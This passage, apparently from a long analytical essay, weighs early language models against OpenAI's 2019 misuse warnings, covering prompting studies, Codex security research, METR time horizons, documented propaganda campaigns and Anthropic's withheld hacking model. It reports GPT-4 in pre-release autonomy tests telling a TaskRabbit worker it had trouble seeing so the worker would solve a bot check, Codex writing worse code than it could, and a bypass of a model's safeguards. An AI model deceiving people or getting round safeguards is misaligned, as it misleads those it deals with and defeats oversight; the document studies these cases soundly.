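The results partly answer Marcus and Davis's objection that users can't tell which wording will work. One phrase improved scores on arithmetic, on working out dates and on tracking objects as people swapped them. But the exact words still mattered. The score on MultiArith was 58% with "Let's think" and 19% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with the question alone. Some tasks also needed skill in writing prompts. Wei and colleagues mention a task of reversing a list of five items,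 similar to one GPT-3 had failed in Lacker's test. Two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

### Votes, checkers and further training

Several other techniques could improve a finished model, and some combined well with step-by-step prompting. One was to have the model solve a problem many times, with different working each time, and take the most common final answer. Another was to train a second model to check proposed solutions. Kojima and colleagues compiled results for GSM8K, including figures from earlier papers.

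| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on such problems | 33% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 with a checking model | 55% |
| PaLM, question alone | 12.5% |
| PaLM, "Let's think step by step" | 43% |
| PaLM, same phrase, most common of 40 answers | 70% |

PaLM went from solving one problem in eight to more than two in three without any additional training. Taking a vote among 40 solutions takes 40 times as much computing as producing one, but nobody has to know the correct answer to count the votes. The improvement is therefore a real gain in reliability, unlike a demonstration in which a person picks the best of 40 attempts.

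Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it may bring out something the model could already do or teach it something new. Prompting can't explain the whole improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. With the same eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 44% of the MultiArith problems and text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, solved 93%, so the 49-point difference came from OpenAI's work on the newer model.

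A test of a new model therefore sets only a lower bound on what the model can do, as Wei and colleagues say of standard prompting. Anyone who took GPT-3's score under standard prompting in 2020 as the limit of its ability to solve word problems would have been proved badly wrong within two years.

### Retries, leaked questions and weaker models

Informal demonstrations of hidden ability deserve more suspicion than these experiments. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, another LessWrong discussion, describes how easily users could fool themselves by undoing an answer and trying again, trimming the dull end off a passage, and sharing only the transcripts they liked. One reply argued that bad prompts distort results even more, and that critics are more eager to share failures than enthusiasts are to share successes.

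Kojima and colleagues always took the model's most likely words, so each question got a single attempt and retries don't explain the arithmetic results. They chose the best of 16 phrases by comparing them on MultiArith itself, which slightly inflates that phrase's score, but six of the phrases scored above 70%.

Leaked test questions are a more serious possibility, because OpenAI hadn't published the GPT-3.5 training text and MultiArith had been available since 2015. But memorised answers should help a model that answers immediately at least as much as one that writes out its working, and text-davinci-002 got only 18% right when it answered immediately. GSM8K is less likely to have leaked, because it came out in late 2021 and Kojima and colleagues note that text-davinci-002's training data ended in June of that year.

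The gains were also uneven. Step-by-step prompting did little for one-step arithmetic, and it slightly lowered the score on one set of commonsense questions. One of these questions was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model correctly chose a child's room without step-by-step prompting, but with it, the model reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house".

The phrase didn't help the full GPT-2, and a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters solved only 6% of the MultiArith problems even with eight worked examples. Wei and colleagues found that models benefited from writing out their working only once they reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working, which often lowered their scores.

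### How far better prompts close the gap

The evidence differs between models. There is no sign that GPT-2 had reasoning ability that better questions would have revealed. Users could get more out of it by fine-tuning it, as Weiss did to produce comments about Medicaid, but this improved its control of style and subject rather than its reasoning.

Prompting mattered for misuse of GPT-3 mainly because it improved the quality of the writing and gave users more control over it. Better reasoning would have added little to spam or short political messages. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Sabeti had the model write openings for a story with the same title and author each time. He judged the prose better when the prompt introduced the story as award-winning than when it presented it as an amateur's. He printed the first five stories for each prompt rather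 than the best ones. No independent readers rated the stories, but the results suggest that a casual tester with a careless prompt would have underestimated how well GPT-3 could write propaganda.

The hidden ability mattered more for the long-term warnings, because better questions could get a model that nearly always failed at multi-step reasoning to succeed often. But even with worked examples, the GPT-3 of 2020 solved fewer than half of a set of short arithmetic problems, and two years later text-davinci-002 solved about half of the harder school problems. Better questions didn't bring the models anywhere near OpenAI's definition of AGI.

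## Programming, hacking and acting without supervision

The most serious warnings about AI concern systems that could break into computers, help someone build a weapon, or pursue a goal without anyone checking each step. Programming is the best place to look for early signs of these abilities, because hacking requires it and an AI system acting alone works largely by running code.

### What training on code added

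OpenAI's researchers noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a short description, although nobody had trained it to. The ability was rudimentary. A version with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 problems in the test by Chen and colleagues, though the full model, with 175 billion, might have solved a few.

The largest Codex was the same size and solved more than a quarter of the problems on the first try. GPT-3 mostly lacked practice with code, and it doesn't seem to have had a hidden ability that a better prompt would have revealed. The researchers expected Codex to benefit from starting out as GPT-3, which already knew English, and were surprised that a network trained only on code ended up just as good, though it took longer to train. GPT-J, a freely available model with half as many parameters, solved about 11% of the problems, and 8% of its training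 text was code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work.

The table shows how the results improved with size and repeated tries. The last row, for a programming model from the GPT-3.5 series, comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

| Model | Solved in 1 try | Solved within 10 tries | Solved within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 million parameters | 2% | 4% | 9% |
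| Codex, 300 million | 13% | 20% | 36% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21% | 35% | 60% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 29% | 47% | 72% |
| code-davinci-002 (2022) | 47% | 75% | 92% |

Chen and colleagues give both 70.2% and 72.3% for the largest Codex with a hundred tries. Such figures are estimates, because a different hundred tries would give a slightly different result. To make them steadier, the researchers generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that worked. They then calculated the chance that k programs, drawn at random from the 200, would include at least one working program:

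1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 2 of the 200 programs work, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 75% of the time. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with p set to the observed success rate of 1%, gives 63%, and on average it underestimates the model's performance.

The 164 problems were about as hard as easy job interview questions, and Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of them than Codex. Codex did much worse on a collection of problems from programming websites and contests. On the first try, it solved 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems. With a thousand tries per problem, it solved 25% and 3%.

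Codex also did poorly on long instructions. The researchers chained simple steps into test problems, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so five extra steps would cut it by a factor of at least 32. A person who can program two such steps can usually program ten. In another example, Codex was told to add 3 to one number, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It left out one of the subtractions and did not multiply the four numbers.

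### Malicious code and careless code

OpenAI's researchers tried to misuse Codex before other people had much chance to. They found that it was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write parts of them. For instance, it had trouble writing the inputs that attackers use to insert commands into a database, but it could easily write code that encrypts every file in a folder, an ordinary task that ransomware also performs.

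Chen and colleagues found that Codex was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanning software, with no case in which it did better. It offered no advantage over ordinary language models for writing phishing messages. They monitored online forums, where people were keen to train models on code but didn't mention using them for malware. They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

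OpenAI was testing its own product and published no success rates for the malicious code, so outsiders have less evidence to examine than they do for the 164 problems. But the conclusion fits the other results, because a working attack usually takes many steps and Codex got worse with each added step. The researchers also expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as letting the wrong user see a file, and by 2026 that forecast looked sound.

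A more immediate danger was that Codex would write insecure code for people who meant no harm. When Chen and colleagues asked it to set up encryption, it often chose settings that experts agree are unsafe, and larger versions were not clearly better. They called for a larger study. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported one on GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant based on Codex.

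Pearce and colleagues started from a public list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce one of these weaknesses, or a similar one in a chip design. For a website's login page, Copilot suggested code that looked up the user's name in a way that would let visitors run their own database commands. The researchers requested up to 25 suggestions for each program and checked the results with scanning software or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was hardly safer than the rest.

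The researchers had chosen situations where mistakes are easy to make, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to all code from Copilot. They also didn't give the same unfinished programs to people. Copilot had learned from public code that contains many such mistakes, so human programmers might have done no better.

Two years later, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the study with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. In one test of password handling, it fell from 18 out of 20 to none out of 10, but in a test of loading data from an untrusted source, it rose from 5 out of 19 to 17 out of 22. The comparison is rough, because the researchers removed duplicates differently and couldn't find out which version of Copilot the original study had used.

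Codex also gave OpenAI an early example of a problem that matters for the long-term warnings. Chen and colleagues called it misalignment, meaning that a system is able to do what its user wants but does something else. When a user's existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. This happened because Codex had learned to continue a file in the most likely way, and buggy code is most likely to be followed by more buggy code.

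The Codex researchers thought the problem was unlikely to cause much harm in Codex itself, but they expected it to become more dangerous as models improved. This was a forecast, like those in the GPT-2 announcement, except that the researchers had measured a small version of the problem.

### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

Short programs are a poor test of whether a model can work unsupervised. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that can be applied to every model from GPT-2 onwards. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

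The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour research problems.

| Time for a skilled person | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program |
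| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster |

To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed people with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Staff timed the shortest tasks with a special program, because a few seconds spent opening a window would have ruined the measurement. For each task, the researchers averaged the times of only the successful attempts. They had to estimate the times for 21 of the longer tasks.

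On the longer tasks, each model worked through a program called a scaffold, which ran the model's commands and showed it the results until it submitted an answer. The researchers ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted this formula to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the model's time horizon, in the same units as t. The number β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers know t and the model's results, and they find the values of h and β that fit them best.

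When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel. The formula then gives σ(0), which is one half. It's easier to use in this equivalent form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR (2026) gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the model's horizon. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on a task four times as long.

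### GPT-3 and a ten-minute task

Kwa and colleagues report a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data. The last two are from a revised set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
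| GPT-3 (substitute) | 2020 | 9 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3.5 (substitute) | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Revised |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Revised |

Ten minutes is about the length of the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, such as setting up a common piece of software. To predict GPT-3's chance of completing one, take t = 600 seconds and h = 8.9 seconds. With β = 1, the result is

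p = 1 / (1 + 600/8.9) ≈ 1.5%

The value of β is approximate, because Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A factor of four corresponds to β = 1, and a factor of six to β ≈ 0.77, which would raise GPT-3's predicted success rate to almost 4%.

Even this is probably too generous, because the model METR tested in place of GPT-3 scored zero on all the tasks in the two longer collections. Part of the problem was that it couldn't give commands in the required format. When reminded to put each command inside a particular pair of tags, it wrote a list of commands in its own format. Further training or a scaffold that accepted more formats might have helped, but a model can't work unsupervised if it can't reliably operate its tools.

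### How far to trust the early figures

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models before METR could test them. METR instead used two later models that OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, though nobody can now check how closely they matched the originals. It plotted their results at the original models' release dates.

GPT-2 couldn't attempt the longer tasks because it can process only a short stretch of text at a time. The researchers gave it zero on those tasks, which seems fair because the GPT-3 substitute had also scored zero. The horizons of these two models therefore depend almost entirely on the 66 one-step tasks. Some of these are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right, and the formula doesn't correct for this. The 36-second figure for GPT-3.5 has another weakness, which is that METR had few tasks of about that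 length.

METR also didn't rerun these early models on its revised tasks, partly because the models would have needed a different scaffold. Among the models it did rerun, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The table therefore combines results measured on two slightly different scales.

The highest estimates are also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's analysis. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. A test can't measure a model's limit precisely when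 the model solves many of the hardest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

None of this changes the basic contrast. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than 2,000 times as long as GPT-3's, and it would still be more than 200 times as long if METR had underestimated GPT-3's by a factor of ten.

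It's harder to say what a horizon means outside the test. It measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. METR also explains that a model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

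The human times depend on who does the task. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 36 seconds might take an experienced employee only a few seconds. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

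Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it's hard to say what we can learn from the measure, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers were a small, biased sample. The tasks are tidier than most work. A computer marks all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves dealing with other people. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones.

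METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff didn't find any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These objections cast doubt on whether long horizons show that AI can replace employees. They matter much less when judging the early models, which failed even when the task was clear, self-contained and easy to mark.

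### The first formal tests for autonomy and weapons risk

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, check whether early versions of the model could copy themselves to other computers and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with the model, describes GPT-4 as ineffective at this.

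The best-known episode from the tests of whether GPT-4 could survive on its own involved a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had trouble seeing. The worker then solved a puzzle meant to keep bots out. This was one step in a plan that the testers had helped with, so it shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone when a task called for it, but not that it could survive on its own. Its failure to do so in the tests is also limited evidence, because the testers did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune it for these tasks.

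OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published an experiment on biological weapons in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 100 biology experts and students, all of whom could use the internet and half of whom could also use GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on questions about planning an attack, but the difference could have been due to chance. RAND had small teams play attackers, and experts judged the plans of teams with a language model no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest advantage.

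Nobody ran comparable tests on GPT-3 at its release, so there is no direct evidence on whether it could copy itself or help with a weapon. The closest equivalent for any of the early models was OpenAI's work on Codex a year later. The indirect evidence on GPT-3 is strong, though. It did hardly better than guessing on college chemistry questions, and the model substituted for it couldn't complete METR's one-minute tasks. GPT-3 would almost certainly have failed a test of autonomy that early versions of GPT-4 failed.

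## When the abilities warned about arrived

In 2019, OpenAI warned that language models could be used to write misleading news, impersonate people, and produce abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages. People showed fairly soon that language models could help with most of these. Documented cases of real use took longer to appear, and evidence of large effects is still scarce.

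### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023 to compare it before and after it adopted a language model.

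At first DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from the American website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September it stopped copying and began publishing articles that had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories from Fox News or Russian state media, but original wording. An article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included stray notes from the model, such as a reminder that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

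The notice may name the wrong model, because language models don't reliably identify themselves and OpenAI also offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then. But OpenAI hadn't yet withdrawn GPT-3, so an early model may have done one of the tasks OpenAI had warned about, four years and seven months after the warning.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

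The researchers also measured how varied the articles were. A program estimated the share pᵢ of each article that concerned each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence that the site covered more subjects, because entropy measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the differences between articles.

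To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 Americans. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers of both sets found the website equally credible.

The stray notes suggest that nobody checked every article before publication. GPT-3's developers had thought a disinformation operation would need someone to do this, but DC Weekly ran for more than two months without thorough checking. The notes also helped researchers work out how the site operated.

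DC Weekly's best-known success is weaker evidence for the power of AI. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The story was one of more than a dozen carefully crafted fictions. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine. AI made that news cheaper to produce, but the study doesn't show that AI-written articles changed public opinion.

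Other propagandists have since stopped depending on companies like OpenAI. According to Euromaidan Press' *The Register*, a Russian network called CopyCop launched more than 200 websites in 2025 and ran its own models, based on Meta's freely available Llama 3.

### Many campaigns, small audiences

OpenAI's own reports cover a wider range of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes deceptive employment schemes and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. According to the next edition, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025.

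The criminals in OpenAI's October report mostly added AI to methods they already used. A scam network apparently based in Cambodia wanted to work faster and make fewer errors, and a group of Chinese-language accounts asked for help with phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. This could be a real advantage because clumsy English often gives a scam away, but it only modestly improves an existing type of crime.

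Influence campaigns often had small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute in Israel that published an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms. Typical posts received few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Much of the effort did not involve AI. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work.

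The most successful campaign OpenAI had found by October 2026, a Russian operation described in its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also relied mainly on older methods. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

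KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less to generate fake material. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, they also asked it to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on their claims of success.

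The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles credited to seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors. About a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, the operators also generated batches of political comments, but these attracted little engagement. Unlike the comments, the articles could reach the outlets' existing readers.

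Propagandists had reached huge audiences without language models. During the 2016 US election, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, which reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week in 2023. Language models greatly reduced the labour needed to produce that much text, but they didn't provide an audience.

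The following table summarises the dates. Real use may have begun earlier, because companies and researchers can report only what they detect.

| Misuse OpenAI listed | Early convincing demonstration | Documented real use after November 2022 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | 2019: readers found selected GPT-2 stories about as credible as a real one | September 2023: DC Weekly | 2.4 times the output, with no clear loss of persuasiveness |
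| Impersonating others online | Autumn 2020: a GPT-3 bot posed as a person on Reddit for more than a week | From July 2025: Iran's invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets; influence on readers unknown |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | October 2019: GPT-2 wrote over half the comments in a public consultation; 2022: bots flooded a 4chan board | By June 2025: comment spam apparently from the Philippines | Later political campaigns often drew few views |
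| Spam and phishing | By March 2022: OpenAI had caught GPT-3 users producing medical spam | By October 2025: help with phishing and scams | More fluent messages and less work for scammers |

People were using language models to write spam within about three years of OpenAI's warning, and propaganda within five. The record is biased in both directions. OpenAI catches campaigns that use its models carelessly, and a more skilful campaign might have had more influence. But companies also have a reason to publicise disruptions of campaigns that almost nobody saw.

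### Another withheld model

Three of the seven authors OpenAI listed on its GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it was withholding a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The danger this time was hacking, as Anthropic reported that its models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

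Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

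For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document, so outsiders couldn't check those findings in April. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check the findings and recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
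| Evidence offered | Selected samples, benchmark scores and a version that wrote product reviews | Thousands of reported flaws, with details of some already fixed |
| Who could check it early on | Anyone could test the smallest version; selected researchers later got the larger ones | Partner organisations, the programmers who maintained the software, and the UK government's testers |
| Plan for release | Discuss the decision again in six months | Release similar models once safeguards were strong enough |
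| What the public received | The full model, to download, after almost nine months | A similar model with safeguards, on company servers, after two months |

Anthropic's evidence was stronger partly because hacking is easier to test than propaganda. Software maintainers can run an attack and see whether it works. In 2019, GPT-2's unicorn story was clearly fluent, but nobody could tell from it whether a disinformation campaign would succeed.

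### Outside tests and sceptics

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

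If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% on each step (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963). Codex's success rate had fallen by at least half with each extra step in much simpler programming problems. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, though, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

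UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the model was close to its rivals on isolated tasks. Its clearest lead was on long attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in 3 of 10.

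Some security experts thought Anthropic had published too little evidence. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that the company seemed to be acting responsibly, but compared its examples to a highlight reel. They asked how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist, since skilled people would still need to check the results of a tool that raised thousands of false alarms. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published findings with smaller public models. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, although finding a flaw is easier when the tester already knows there is one.

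Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answered the question about false alarms. The model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. About one in ten was a false alarm, and the model had overrated the severity of more than a quarter.

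Schneier remained unconvinced in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and thought it suspicious that programmers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, and that the volunteers who maintain the software were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down.

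Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since finding a flaw with AI can take much less work than fixing it safely. Schneier's denial is harder to reconcile with Mozilla's experience. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model in an earlier version of Firefox. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, also said that AI-written security reports had been mostly worthless until what he called a sudden switch, according to The Decoder.

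### What happened after the restriction

Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when safeguards detect a request on certain dangerous topics, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards only to selected organisations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow" (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*).

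Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter.

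Hackers were already using AI before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into several. According to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), the company estimated that AI had automated 80% to 90% of the operation, and experts had thought such attacks were 12 to 18 months away.

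By autumn 2026, defenders were struggling with the number of flaws AI was finding. Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes in October, about ten times the usual number, according to CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian summary of New York Times reporting. In November a series of outages affected email, banking and air travel in the United States. US officials saw no sign of hackers, and according to the summary, faulty security updates caused most of the outages.

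The link to AI is uncertain for most of these outages. Microsoft attributed its outage to a network change unrelated to AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly tied only one outage to AI, at the National Security Agency, which was fixing a flaw that people had found with a lot of help from AI. CNews adds that most real attacks still exploited old flaws that companies had failed to fix. Anthropic's claim about what its model could do is therefore better supported than any claim that AI-assisted hacking has already caused a disaster.

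### The warnings as forecasts

OpenAI gave no dates in its 2019 post and wrote only that it could "imagine" the four misuses. That prediction could hardly fail, so OpenAI deserves little credit for getting it right. Suppose a well-informed forecaster would be right about a vague prediction 99% of the time and an ignorant one 95% of the time. The well-informed forecaster is then only 1.04 times as likely to be right. For a precise, dated prediction, the figures might be 50% and 10%, which would make the well-informed forecaster five times as likely to be right.

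Jack Clark did give journalists dates, roughly early 2020 to early 2022. His forecast was about right for the ability itself, because GPT-3's short news articles could pass as human-written by mid-2020. But it looks too early for actual propaganda campaigns, since DC Weekly adopted AI about a year and a half after that period ended.

OpenAI predicted that more computing power and data would improve language models. It gave no date, but the prediction could have been proved wrong if larger models had stopped improving. GPT-3 supported it within 16 months. GPT-3's developers later predicted that malicious users would become more interested once models were more reliable and easier to control. Documented misuse increased after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT was also much easier to use, so it is unclear whether ease of use mattered more than better reliability and control.

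In 2026, Anthropic warned that similar hacking abilities would soon spread. It gave no date, but evidence soon followed. By May, the AI Security Institute had found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend it had estimated, in which hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic also warned that the consequences could be severe, which is harder to judge, partly because the company gave defenders early access to prevent them.

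People can reasonably disagree about whether misuse of later models vindicates a warning attached to GPT-2. One argument that it does is that OpenAI warned about systems *like* GPT-2 and said the concern would grow over time. GPT-3 used essentially the same method on a larger scale, and DC Weekly apparently used GPT-3 or a close successor. If OpenAI had waited to give the warning until a model was already dangerous, nobody would have had time to prepare. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

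The argument against counting misuse of later models as confirmation of OpenAI's warning is that OpenAI withheld a particular model, GPT-2, which makes sense as protection only if releasing that model would have done harm. Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019, and there is no well-documented case of a major propaganda campaign using it. If misuse of any later model counted, OpenAI could never have been wrong. An early alarm can also make later ones less credible, as John Thickstun's 2026 complaint about OpenAI's publicity illustrates.

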